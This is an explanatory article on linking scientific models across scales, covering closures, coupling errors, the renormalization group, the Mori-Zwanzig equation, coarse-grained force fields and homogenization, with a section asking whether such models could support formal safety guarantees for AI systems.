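# Linking Scientific Models Across Scales, and Whether the Result Can Support Safety Guarantees

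## Models at different scales and what it means to link them

Multiscale modelling predicts how a system behaves by joining several models of it, each built for a different size or speed. A quantum chemist treats a piece of metal as electrons and nuclei, a materials physicist treats it as a lattice of atoms, and an engineer treats it as a smooth solid with a stiffness and a breaking strength. Each of these is a *level of description*, which is a choice of variables and the laws that relate them. When two models describe the same system, the one with more detail is the *fine model* and the one with fewer variables is the *coarse model*. Engineers link them because the fine model takes too much computation to run at full size, while the coarse model contains numbers that somebody has to supply.

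An aircraft wing spans about as many levels as any engineered object (the sizes below are rough).

| Level | Size | Variables | Laws | What it needs from other levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the alloy | under a nanometre | positions and velocities of atoms | Newton's laws | forces between atoms, from quantum mechanics |
| Metal grains | micrometres to a millimetre | crystal orientation, density of defects | crystal plasticity | elastic constants and defect energies |
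| Panel | millimetres to metres | stress and strain | elasticity, rules for yielding and cracking | stiffness and strength of the metal |
| Whole wing | tens of metres | bending and twisting | structural dynamics | stiffness of panels and joints, air loads |
| Airflow | millimetres to tens of metres | velocity, pressure, temperature | Navier-Stokes equations | viscosity of air, shape of the wing, incoming wind |
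| Weather | kilometres and up | wind, temperature, humidity | equations of the atmosphere | effects of clouds and small eddies |

Aviation authorities work with the scales in the middle of this table. In *Proof of Structure* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes details (such as joints), sub-components (such as a wing panel), components (such as a whole wing), and full-scale test articles.

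### Why nobody computes a wing from its atoms

In principle, a model of the atoms, or of the electrons inside them, should be enough. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry and much of physics, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. E, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Integrating Machine Learning with Physics-Based Modeling*, quote the remark and think events have confirmed it.

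A cubic millimetre of aluminium holds about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> atoms. The standard way to simulate them is molecular dynamics, which computes the force on every atom, moves each atom a very short way, and repeats. The time step has to be much shorter than the period of the fastest vibration in the crystal. *Capillary fluctuations of surface steps* (2017), a simulation study of copper, used a step of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds), about one sixtieth of that period. With steps of one femtosecond, a second of simulated time takes 10<sup>15</sup> steps, so simulating one cubic millimetre of aluminium for one second takes about 6 × 10<sup>34</sup> atom-steps.

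Bu and Fan (2026), in *Wisevolve Potential Engine*, measured 605 million atom-steps per second on a single graphics processor, for copper with a simple force law. At that rate, simulating the cubic millimetre would take about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. A million such processors would still need about three trillion years, even if speed scaled perfectly with their number.

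Extra processors also help less than this division suggests, because the steps must run one after another. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) reports a speed record set with 12,000 supercomputer nodes simulating 540,000 copper atoms, a speck less than 20 nanometres across. At that speed, simulating one second would take about 18,000 years. The run already had fewer atoms than processor cores, so a bigger machine would be somewhat faster but leave more and more of its cores idle.

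Atomistic kinetic Monte Carlo skips the vibrations of atoms by jumping from one rearrangement to the next and calculating how much time passed in between. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, use this method on the steel of nuclear reactor vessels, which has to last 40 to 60 years. They report that the largest earlier runs covered around 10<sup>5</sup> cubic micrometres, a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and that the best earlier methods would need about 30 years on a leading supercomputer to simulate one year of service. Their own method uses a neural network to choose the rearrangements and ran 162 to 452 times faster than the classical method on a single processor. To model a whole vessel, they still divide it into blocks and treat each block as a statistical unit rather than reconstructing the vessel atom by atom, which brings back a coarse level.

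### Keeping some variables and replacing the rest

A coarse model keeps certain variables, the *resolved* ones, and leaves out the *unresolved* ones. Write *u* for the resolved variables and *v* for the rest. The fine model then has the form

$$\frac{du}{dt} = F(u, v), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = G(u, v).$$

The equation for *u* is exact but useless by itself, since it still contains *v*. A *closure* is a rule that expresses the effect of the unresolved variables through the resolved ones. In the simplest case it is a function *h* that gives *v* from *u*, and the coarse model becomes

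$$\frac{du}{dt} = F(u, h(u)).$$

This is an *effective equation*: it involves the resolved variables alone, and its coefficients summarize the fine structure.

When someone pulls a bar of wing alloy along its length, Newton's second law relates the acceleration of each slice of the bar to the stress on its two faces. It doesn't determine the size of that stress, which depends on what the atoms are doing. Hooke's law sets the stress equal to stiffness times stretch, so a single number, the stiffness, represents the combined effect of some 10<sup>19</sup> atoms. For aluminium, the stiffness is about 70 gigapascals.

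It does so very well until the metal yields. After that, the stress also depends on how the bar was loaded earlier, so one number is no longer enough. E and colleagues report that the accuracy of closures varies in a similar way across physics. For dense gases, the closure is an equation of state, a function of just two variables, and it gives a very accurate model. For solids, they find hardly any universally accepted continuum model beyond linear elasticity, and they call plasticity, the permanent deformation of metals, "even more problematic". This is a problem for modelling wings, which fail by yielding and cracking.

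Hooke's law works because of *scale separation*, a wide gap in size or speed between the resolved and the unresolved processes. Atoms in a metal vibrate about once every 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds, while a large wing flexes about once a second. During one flex the atoms vibrate trillions of times and settle into a state that depends only on how far the metal is stretched. The gap closes at the tip of a crack, where stress from metres of structure concentrates on a few rows of atomic bonds, and whether those bonds break determines what happens to the structure. E and colleagues write that scale separation often breaks down for the most interesting problems, and they count this among the reasons multiscale modelling achieved less than its advocates had expected twenty years earlier.

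### Sequential and concurrent links

In *sequential* linking, the fine model runs first and supplies a parameter to the coarse model, which then runs on its own. For example, a materials physicist computes an alloy's elastic constants from a model of its atoms, and a structural engineer enters them into a model of a panel. NASA slides on materials engineering call the rule for calculating stress from strain the "handshake" between the people who design a material and the people who design with it. Sequential linking takes little computation, but the modeler must know in advance which quantities matter. *An Overview of Multiscale Simulations of Materials* identifies this as the method's main weakness, and adds that the coarse models often assume locality, meaning that the response at a given place and time depends only on conditions at that place and time.

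In *concurrent* linking, both models run together and exchange data as they go. They may cover neighbouring regions, such as atoms around a crack tip and a smooth solid everywhere else, or they may share one region. *Multiscale modeling, discretization, and algorithms* (2016), a survey in biomechanics, makes the same distinction. When the models share a region, the coarse model typically calls the fine one for a stress or a reaction rate that no formula supplies. In the class of models that *Semi-intrusive uncertainty propagation for multiscale models* (2018) treats, this call happens at every coarse time step, and the fine model usually accounts for most of the computation. Concurrent methods don't need a list of parameters drawn up in advance, but they do need a join between running models, which *An Overview of Multiscale Simulations of Materials* describes as both hard to get right and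 critical to the result.

Linked models also differ in whether information passes one way or both ways. A weather model can supply gusts to a wing model and receive nothing back, since one wing hardly disturbs the weather. But models of the wing and the air around it must exchange information both ways, because pressure bends the wing and the bent wing changes the pressure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *CS 25.301 Loads*, requires engineers to account for the redistribution of loads whenever deflection would significantly change them.

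Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Survey of Multiscale and Multiphysics Applications and Communities* (2012) calls one-way links acyclic and two-way links cyclic, while *Review of Physics-based and Data-driven Multiscale Simulation Methods for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2021) uses "serial" and "concurrent" for roughly the same contrast. Timing and direction are better kept separate, because a weather model that runs alongside a wing model and supplies it with gust data is both concurrent and one-way.

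It also matters which variables link the models. *Data-driven modelling of biological multi-scale processes* (2015) separates variables that depend on the state of only one model from states that both models share. For example, gust speed comes from the weather model alone. The position of the wing's skin is a state in both the air model and the structural model, so the two solvers must produce the same value for it.

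### Where error enters

Even if every model in such a chain is respectable, the prediction can go wrong in at least five places.

A closure can give wrong results outside the conditions where it holds. Hooke's law, for example, overestimates the stress in a panel that has yielded, and nothing in the formula shows that it no longer applies.

*Interface error* can arise at the boundary in space where two models meet, even if each model is accurate alone. Suppose a block of simulated atoms around a crack tip sits inside a coarse grid that represents the rest of the panel. The grid cannot carry the shortest vibrations, so they bounce back at the boundary and heat the crack tip. In a real panel, that heat would escape into the surrounding metal.

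The timing of the exchange also causes problems, because solvers that take turns work with old data. If the structural solver uses the air pressure from the start of a step while the wing moves during that step, the two solvers calculate different amounts of energy crossing the wing's skin. The surplus energy can grow into an oscillation that the real wing does not have.

*Surrogates* are models, usually learned from data, that replace others needing much more computation. Materials physicists now use neural networks trained on quantum calculations to supply the forces between atoms. *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials* (Tan, Jasperson and colleagues, 2026) compared one such network, NequIP, with an older, hand-designed force law for copper. The two agreed well on many properties of undisturbed metal, and the network's lattice spacing was within 0.3 percent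 of the measured value. The researchers then simulated a cracked block 50 nanometres wide, stretching and releasing it ten times, for 72 combinations of temperature, crystal direction and load. The crack broke through the block in 28 runs with the network and 32 with the older law, but it closed up and vanished in 31 runs with the network and only 6 with the older law.

Tan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the energy of a stacking fault, a misplaced layer in the crystal. The network predicts 6.4 millijoules per square metre, while the older law and experiments both give about 45. Worryingly, a standard check would have missed the difference, because the ratio that theorists use to predict whether a crack tip blunts or splits was 7.7 for the network and 7.6 for the older law. There is no direct measurement of such tiny cracks to show which model is right, though the older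 law matches the measured fault energy. If the network is wrong here, the error is dangerous, because it predicts that cracks heal when they would actually remain. Its output also doesn't show when the atoms have moved into arrangements unlike any in its training data.

The last source is uncertain inputs, such as the exact thickness of every panel, the composition of every batch of alloy or the strongest gust of the next thirty years. This uncertainty passes through every model in the chain. The direct way to measure its effect is to run the whole chain many times with different inputs, which is seldom practical when a single run already takes a lot of computing.

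### Average accuracy and guaranteed bounds

How much these errors matter depends on what the model is for, as the Airbus A380 shows. Under the certification rules, a wing has to carry its limit load, the largest load that engineers expect in service, and then 1.5 times that load without failing. The test wing broke on 14 February 2006, a date inferred from *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (AviationPros, 2006). It had reached about 1.45 times limit load, 3.3 percent short of the target. Yet the computer model had estimated the point of failure to within 3 percent, according to *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (AIN, 2006).

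For most design work, an error of 3 percent in predicting the strength of such a complicated structure is excellent. But Alain Garcia, then head of engineering at Airbus, said the calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" because the company had been saving weight (HeraldNet, *A380 wing tests*, 2006). With no margin, any overestimate of the wing's strength means a failed test. Airbus began installing a strengthening package on wings in production, the journalist Max Kingsley-Jones reported.

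The difference can be put exactly. Let *C* be the set of load cases that the wing may meet, *s(c)* the true stress in case *c*, and *m(c)* the stress that the model predicts. A designer is usually content if the difference between *s(c)* and *m(c)* is small on average over typical cases. A safety proof needs a number *b* such that

$$s(c) \le m(c) + b \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

Neither property implies the other. A model can be accurate to a tenth of a percent in nearly all cases and badly wrong in one rare gust. A crude model that always predicts twice the true stress is poor on average, yet it gives a valid bound with *b* = 0, although a wing built to satisfy it would be far too heavy. The wording of EASA's rule allows both kinds of model, since it requires that the loads "conservatively approximate or closely represent actual conditions".

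Aviation relies on physical tests as well as models. The FAA requires proof for each critical loading condition but accepts that testing everything is impractical in most cases, so much of the proof comes from analysis. However, it regards finite-element models of complex modern structures as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. Slides on NASA's Vision 2040 programme, which the National Academies host, list relying on simulation instead of physical testing as a future goal.

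In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees of this kind for AI systems and doubt that tests alone can provide them. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Conditions may change as human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

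Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. For an AI autopilot, the world model would cover the aircraft, the air and the gusts, and the specification might be that the stress in the wing never exceeds a set limit. The verifier would have to establish this for every gust the world model permits. Where feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to permit too much rather than too little. Their most ambitious version would be a *sound abstraction* of physics, a coarse model whose permitted behaviours include everything the fine model can do. They suggest assembling it from modules, just as science describes fluids as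 made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. A proof about such an assembly would apply to a real wing only if the assembly's closures, joins and surrogates each had error bounds.

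## Removing small or fast variables: the renormalization group and the Mori-Zwanzig equation

Hooke's law is a closure found by experiment. For some systems, physicists can instead derive the coarse model by eliminating the unresolved variables from the fine one. The *renormalization group* does this for systems in thermal equilibrium, removing the smallest details first, then the next smallest, and so on. The *Mori-Zwanzig equation* does it for systems that change over time. Both calculations start out exact, so physicists can see what a later approximation discards.

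### Removing every second spin

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. Each site has a spin $s$ of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. In one dimension the sites form a chain, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

$$e^{K(s_1 s_2 + s_2 s_3 + s_3 s_4 + \dots)},$$

where $K$ is the strength of the coupling divided by the temperature. A cold chain has a large $K$ and long runs of aligned spins. At $K = 0$ the spins are random.

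Suppose only the odd-numbered spins matter. Spin $s_2$ appears in just two terms, so summing over its two values gives

$$\sum_{s_2 = \pm 1} e^{K s_2 (s_1 + s_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1 + s_3)\big).$$

This equals $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling $K'$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$ would give $Ae^{K'}$ and $Ae^{-K'}$, where $A$ is a constant. The two descriptions match if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, that is, if

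$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K.$$

The thinned chain is therefore another Ising chain with a weaker coupling, and this result is exact. Starting from $K = 1$, repeated thinning gives couplings of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The physics stays the same. For example, correlations between spins fade over about 3.7 spacings at $K = 1$ and 1.8 spacings at $K = 0.66$, but each spacing is twice as long after thinning, so the distance is unchanged.

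A *fixed point* is a coupling that the thinning step leaves unchanged. The chain has only two, $K = 0$ and infinite $K$. Repeated thinning shrinks any finite coupling towards zero, so at any temperature above absolute zero the chain looks random at large enough scales and never becomes a magnet.

On a square lattice, elimination is more complicated because each removed spin has four neighbours. Summing over it creates couplings between diagonal neighbours and a coupling among all four spins. The next step creates still more, so the modeler has to drop some of them. A textbook approximation adds the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one and drops the four-spin coupling, which gives $K' = \tfrac{3}{8}\ln\cosh 4K$. This rule has a new fixed point at $K = 0.507$. Weaker couplings shrink to zero and stronger ones grow without limit, so the fixed point marks the temperature at which the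 lattice becomes a magnet. The exact value is 0.441, so the approximation is about 15 percent too high.

### Why different materials share exponents

Near a fixed point, each step shrinks all lengths by a factor $b$ and multiplies a small deviation $\delta$ by a constant factor, $b^y$. The correlation length therefore grows as $\delta^{-1/y}$ as the system approaches the transition, where $1/y$ is a *critical exponent*. The square-lattice shortcut gives 0.93 for this exponent, and the exact value is 1.

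A coupling is *relevant* if its deviation grows from step to step ($y > 0$) and *irrelevant* if its deviation shrinks ($y < 0$). For a simple magnet, the relevant couplings are the distance from the critical temperature and the external magnetic field. The exact shape of the lattice and weak couplings to more distant neighbours are irrelevant, because their effects fade as the scale grows.

Two materials with quite different atoms can therefore approach the same fixed point and share its exponents. The magnetization of a magnet with one preferred axis vanishes near its critical temperature $T_c$ roughly as $(T_c - T)^{0.326}$. The density difference between a liquid and its vapour vanishes with the same exponent. Physicists call this *universality*, and it explains how a crude coarse model can get some quantities exactly right.

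The renormalization group is less useful for engineering. The critical temperature and the stiffness and strength of an alloy all depend on the details that the method discards as irrelevant, so someone still has to calculate these properties for each material.

### Eliminating a variable that changes in time

Consider two quantities that influence each other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + by, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cx - dy.$$

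Let $x$ be the resolved variable. Solving the second equation as if $x$ were known, and putting the answer into the first, gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + bc\int_0^t e^{-d(t-s)}\,x(s)\,ds + b\,e^{-dt}\,y(0).$$

Only the starting value of $y$ remains, and the equation is still exact. But the rate of change of $x$ now depends on past values of $x$, through a *memory term*. The weighting function inside the integral, the *memory kernel*, decays exponentially over a time of about $1/d$.

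If $x$ barely changes during that time, $x(s)$ is nearly $x(t)$ wherever the kernel matters, and the integral is close to $x(t)/d$. This gives a closure without memory, in which $x$ decays at the rate $1 - bc/d$. A better approximation lets $x$ change at a constant rate while the kernel fades, and gives a decay rate of $(1 - bc/d)/(1 + bc/d^2)$.

| | Memoryless rate | Corrected rate | True slow rate |
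|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 100$, $bc = 50$ | 0.5 | 0.4975 | 0.4975 |
| $d = 1$, $bc = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.293 |

When $d = 100$, the scales are well separated and the memoryless rate is within 1 percent of the true rate. The memoryless rate is about 70 percent too high when $d = 1$, where the scales are not separated. In that case, starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the true value of $x$ at time 10 is 0.027, while the memoryless equation gives 0.007. The correction factor is a partial warning of this error. The relative error is about $bc/d^2$ when that number is small, and $bc/d^2$ is 0.005 for $d = 100$ and 0.5 for $d = 1$.

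### The Mori-Zwanzig equation

In the 1960s Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori extended this elimination to general systems. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the operator that turns any quantity into its rate of change, so a quantity $X$ becomes $e^{t\mathcal{L}}X$ after time $t$. A *projection* $\mathcal{P}$ replaces a quantity with an estimate that uses only the resolved variables, and $\mathcal{Q} = 1 - \mathcal{P}$ gives the part the estimate misses.

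The rate of change of $X$ at time $t$ is $e^{t\mathcal{L}}\mathcal{L}X$, which splits into $e^{t\mathcal{L}}\mathcal{P}\mathcal{L}X$ and $e^{t\mathcal{L}}\mathcal{Q}\mathcal{L}X$. The part with $\mathcal{P}$ already depends on the resolved variables alone. To deal with the other part, physicists use the Dyson-Duhamel identity, which relates the full evolution $e^{t\mathcal{L}}$ to an artificial one, $e^{t\mathcal{Q}\mathcal{L}}$, that follows only what the projection misses. Write $F_t = e^{t\mathcal{Q}\mathcal{L}}\mathcal{Q}\mathcal{L}X$ for the missed part after the artificial evolution has run for a time $t$. The result is

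$$\frac{dX_t}{dt} = \underbrace{e^{t\mathcal{L}}\mathcal{P}\mathcal{L}X}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\int_0^t e^{s\mathcal{L}}\,\mathcal{P}\mathcal{L}F_{t-s}\,ds}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{F_t}_{\text{fluctuating force}}.$$

In the two-variable example, with a projection that sets $y$ to zero, the drift is $-x$, the memory is the exponential integral, and the fluctuating force is the term with $y(0)$, which looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know $y(0)$.

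The equation does not by itself reduce the computation. Gouasmi, Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *A Priori Estimation of Memory Effects in Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems*, point out that even for a linear system it requires exponentials of a matrix almost as large as the original problem. For nonlinear systems, the kernel has no known formula, and computing it requires solving an equation with as many dimensions as the full system has variables. In practice, modelers approximate the kernel, for example in turbulence, or learn it from data.

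How much hidden information can matter is clear from a very simple flow, a substance that drifts to the right at constant speed. If a coarse cell consists of two fine cells, the contents (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average, but the second reaches the next coarse cell sooner. Polemitis, Christakis and Drikakis (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Memory, Conditioning, and Dissipative Decay in Coarse Upwind Finite-Volume Prediction*, studied a standard numerical scheme for this flow on a ring of $P$ coarse cells with $r$ fine cells each. They proved that exact prediction of the averages over $L$ steps takes

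$$P + (P-1)\min(L,\, r-1)$$

numbers. With 100 coarse cells of ten fine cells each, predicting nine steps ahead takes 991 numbers out of 1,000, so an exact coarse model would be hardly smaller than the fine one. Fortunately, much of this information has little effect in practice, because the scheme smooths fine differences away.

### What mathematicians have proved about it

How firmly the equation is established depends on the projection. Mori's projection gives the best estimate that is proportional to the chosen observable. *On the generalized Langevin equation and the Mori projection operator technique* (Widder, Zimmer and Schilling, 2026) proves the equation for this case under mild conditions. Zwanzig's projection averages over all hidden states compatible with the resolved variables, so its estimate can be any function of those variables, including a nonlinear one.

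The derivation of Zwanzig's nonlinear version, which models of molecules use, is still an open problem, as Widder and Schilling (2026) explain in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*. Nobody has shown in general that the artificial evolution $e^{t\mathcal{Q}\mathcal{L}}$ exists and is unique, so the Dyson-Duhamel identity is an assumption. An earlier proof showed that solutions exist in a weak sense for systems governed by Hamilton's equations, but it didn't address uniqueness. The standard method of proof fails even for a single frictionless mass on a spring. These gaps don't make the equation wrong, but an error bound derived from it would rest on an unproved step.

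Widder and Schilling are also sceptical about Mori's version as a tool for prediction. Its memory kernel contains the same information as the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly the observable's values at different times are related. Modelers usually compute the kernel from a measured autocorrelation and replace the fluctuating force with Gaussian noise. If the starting values are also Gaussian, the simulation only reproduces the statistics that went in. Drawing whole trajectories from a Gaussian distribution with the measured autocorrelation would give the same result with less numerical error.

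Their last objection is to the word "memory". The memory term appears because the resolved and unresolved variables are coupled, and a different choice of variables can remove it. In the two-variable example with $d = 1$ and $b = c = 0.707$, the sum $x + y$ decays at a rate of $1 - b$, or 0.293, and its equation has no memory term. Widder and Schilling construct a similar split into slow and fast parts for a broad class of systems, including those in equilibrium, which also removes the memory term. A large memory term may therefore mean only that the modeler chose awkward variables.

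### Force fields for groups of atoms

Chemists use the same kind of elimination for proteins, polymers and liquids. They replace each group of atoms with a single bead and look for the forces between beads. If $u(r)$ is the energy of the atoms at positions $r$, and $\Xi$ is the rule that turns atom positions into bead positions $R$, the right energy function for the beads is the *potential of mean force*,

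$$W(R) = -k_B T \ln \int e^{-u(r)/k_B T}\,\delta(\Xi r - R)\,dr,$$

up to a constant. Here $T$ is the temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the delta function restricts the integral to atomic arrangements that put the beads at $R$. Beads with this energy visit every arrangement exactly as often as they would in the atomistic model, so $W$ plays the same role as $K'$ in the spin chain.

The integral has too many dimensions to compute. In *force matching*, researchers run an atomistic simulation, record the force on each bead, and fit an energy function by minimizing the mean squared error between its forces and the recorded ones. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough function, the fit converges to $W$. But real data are noisy because the atoms around a bead constantly push it in different directions.

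Park, Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff (2026), in *Scaling Transferable Coarse-graining with Mean Force Matching*, reduced the noise by holding the beads still and averaging the forces over 2 to 4 nanoseconds of atomistic simulation. A network trained on 2,000 such averages had a lower error than one trained on 750,000 instantaneous forces. Park and colleagues then tested three network designs on proteins that were not in the training data. One was Trp-cage, a protein of 20 amino acids that has a folded state, a misfolded state and two unfolded states in the atomistic simulation. Two of the designs reproduced these states when trained on a larger set of averaged forces, but couldn't reliably distinguish folded from unfolded when trained on instantaneous forces. The third design, SchNet, failed to stabilize the folded state with any training method.

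Even the best models gave the states different probabilities than the atomistic simulation did. The errors were largest for the rare transition states between them, which matter most for how fast a protein folds. The models are real progress on proteins outside their training data, but they still need too much computation to speed up sampling dramatically.

### Why a fitted model fails at another temperature

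$W$ depends on temperature, so a fit to data from one temperature is valid only at that temperature. $W$ equals $U_W - TS_W$, where $U_W$ is an average energy and $S_W$ is an entropy that depends on how many atomic arrangements each bead arrangement allows.

As an invented example, suppose a protein's unfolded state has 20 kilojoules per mole more energy than its folded state but allows 3,000 times as many atomic arrangements. At 300 kelvin the two effects cancel, and the protein spends half its time unfolded. At 350 kelvin it should be unfolded about 76 percent of the time. A model fitted at 300 kelvin contains only the difference in $W$ between the two states, which is zero, so it still predicts 50 percent at 350 kelvin.

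Venturin and Clementi (2026), in *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins*, built a network that predicts energy and entropy separately and satisfies the thermodynamic relation between them exactly. They tested it on chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids, with 250 microseconds of atomistic simulation across five temperatures. Trained on data from 320 and 380 kelvin, the model convincingly reproduced how the behaviour of this very small protein changes with temperature between 300 and 400 kelvin.

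A change of composition causes the same trouble. The model usually leaves out the solvent, so changing the surroundings changes the average and therefore $W$. For instance, a molecule at the surface of a liquid has fewer neighbours than one in the middle. A model can avoid this failure. *Accurate coarse-graining of small organic molecules in melts and thin films* (2025) describes potentials that depend on the local density and work both in bulk liquids and at surfaces. They also transfer satisfactorily over a broad range of temperatures, and simulations that use them run about 100 times faster than atomistic ones.

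### Why coarse molecules move too fast

Even a perfect $W$ gives only the drift term in the Mori-Zwanzig equation. Simulations that use $W$ alone leave out the memory term and the fluctuating force, which together represent the friction and random kicks from the atoms removed from the model.

*Coarse-Graining of Overdamped Langevin Dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Hudson and Li, 2018) gives an example that isolates the effect. A particle slides down a narrow valley that winds from side to side along the curve $y = \tau\sin\omega x$, and the coarse model keeps only $x$. Averaging over $y$ gives exactly the potential of a straight valley, so the bends don't affect the drift, but they do affect the memory kernel. Integrating Hudson and Li's approximate kernel over time shows that, at low temperature, a model with the drift alone moves too fast by a factor of $1 + \tau^2\omega^2\cos^2\omega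 x$. With $\tau = 1$ and $\omega = 5$, this factor varies between 1 and 26 along the valley, so no single friction constant could correct the speed.

Adjusting a single friction constant is sometimes enough to correct how fast a coarse-grained model diffuses. *Modeling Diffusive Dynamics in Adaptive Resolution Simulation of Liquid Water* (2007) replaced each water molecule with one bead, and the beads diffused about twice as fast as the molecules in the atomistic model. Raising the friction coefficient from 5 to 15 per picosecond restored the right rate and left the structure of the liquid unchanged. For polymers, *Thermodynamically Consistent Coarse-Graining of Polymers* (2015) reports that diffusion can be several orders of magnitude too fast, and that the speed-up grows as each bead replaces more atoms.

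Rudzinski (2019), in *Recent progress towards chemically-specific coarse-grained simulation models with consistent dynamical properties*, warns that coarse-graining changes the relative speeds of different processes, which can make the predicted mechanism qualitatively wrong. A uniform speed-up would be useful, since it would save computing time and rescaling the clock would correct it. *Understanding Dynamics in Coarse-Grained Models* (2024) traces the speed-up to many-body effects in the missing friction and notes that the physical nature of these effects is hard to determine.

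### Restoring hysteresis in a plasma model

Leaving out the unresolved variables can also remove a whole phenomenon. Shaa, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering hysteresis in reduced models of plasma turbulence*, studied a simplified model of turbulence in magnetized plasmas, such as those in fusion experiments. The plasma can be turbulent or settle into bands of flow that suppress the turbulence. In a full simulation on a 512 × 512 grid, the plasma switches from turbulence to bands when a control parameter rises to 0.121, but switches back only when the parameter falls to 0.078. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*, and its width is the gap between the two thresholds, 0.043.

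A coarse model that keeps 12 waves and ignores the rest still has the transition, but its average hysteresis width is only 0.007, compared with 0.0433 in the full simulation. In 14 of 32 runs, the two thresholds were in the wrong order. Shaa and colleagues added one variable to represent the activity of the discarded waves. Turbulence increases this variable, which decays exponentially and damps the bands of flow. Eliminating it would leave an exponential memory kernel, just as eliminating $y$ did in the two-variable example. They also added memoryless damping of the turbulent waves. With these additions, the width rose to 0.0427.

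The match is less impressive than it looks because Shaa and colleagues tuned both additions to the full simulation's hysteresis and selected the 32 runs that came closest to it. They also don't report how much of the improvement comes from memory and how much from the memoryless damping. The flow of particles across the plasma is a fairer test because they didn't use it for tuning. Over 32 conditions, the new model was closer to the full simulation in 19 and the old one in 7, with no clear difference in the other 6. At high values of the control parameter, the new model predicts almost no particle flow, but the full simulation still has some.

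## Averaging over fine structure: homogenization and multiscale computation without a closed formula

Sometimes the detail a modeler wants to remove is a fixed pattern in space, such as the fibres in a composite panel, rather than a fast motion. *Homogenization* is the mathematical theory of replacing a finely patterned material with a uniform one that behaves the same way on large scales. Unlike most ways of linking models, it has theorems about the size of the error.

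### From a patterned material to a uniform one

Suppose heat flows through an object made of a repeating pattern, and let $\varepsilon$ be the length of one repeat divided by the size of the object. The conductivity at position $x$ is $a(x/\varepsilon)$, and the steady temperature $u_\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$-\nabla\cdot\big(a(x/\varepsilon)\,\nabla u_\varepsilon\big) = f,$$

where $f$ is the heat supplied. A direct solution needs a grid finer than the pattern, which is impractical when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

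The *two-scale expansion* is a guess at the form of the answer,

$$u_\varepsilon(x) = u_0(x) + \varepsilon\,u_1(x,\, x/\varepsilon) + \dots,$$

in which $u_0$ is a smooth temperature and $u_1$ is a ripple that repeats with the pattern. The ripple is low but steep. Its height is proportional to $\varepsilon$, but it rises and falls over a distance that is also proportional to $\varepsilon$, so its slope doesn't shrink as the pattern gets finer.

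Armstrong and Kuusi (2024), in *Elliptic homogenization from qualitative to quantitative*, put this guess into the heat equation and collect the largest terms. What remains is a problem on a single repeat of the pattern, the *cell problem*. For an average temperature gradient $e$, it requires a periodic function $\varphi_e$ with

$$-\nabla\cdot\big(a(y)\,(e + \nabla\varphi_e(y))\big) = 0.$$

In physical terms, one imposes the gradient $e$ on the cell as a whole and lets the temperature inside adjust until heat no longer accumulates anywhere. The adjustment $\varphi_e$ is the *corrector*. The *effective coefficient* $\bar a$ is the average heat flow that results:

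$$\bar a\,e = \big\langle a\,(e + \nabla\varphi_e)\big\rangle.$$

The smooth temperature $u_0$ then obeys the original equation with the constant $\bar a$ in place of $a(x/\varepsilon)$. For a three-dimensional material, finding $\bar a$ requires solving three cell problems, one for each direction. A coarse grid is then enough to solve for $u_0$.

### Layers of conductivity 1 and 100

The cell problem has a simple solution for equal layers of two materials with conductivities 1 and 100. When heat flows across the layers, the same amount passes through each one, so the gradient in a layer is $\bar a$ divided by that layer's conductivity. These gradients must average to 1, which gives

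$$\bar a\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{100}\right) = 1, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{0.505} = 1.98.$$

For heat flowing across the layers, the ordinary average of the two conductivities, 50.5, is about 25 times too high, because all the heat has to pass through the poor conductor. Along the layers, heat can travel inside the good conductor, the corrector is zero, and the effective value is 50.5. The uniform replacement therefore conducts differently in different directions, although neither material does.

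In a wall one metre thick with 100 pairs of layers and a temperature difference of 100 degrees, the homogenized model predicts that the temperature falls linearly from one face to the other. The true temperature falls in steps that stay within 0.49 degrees of that line, or 0.049 degrees with 1,000 pairs. But the gradient inside the poor conductor is 1.98 times the homogenized one, however thin the layers are. The same mathematics applies to stretching and stress, and materials break where the stress is highest. A homogenized model gives the average stress, so an engineer who needs the peak stress has to add the corrector back.

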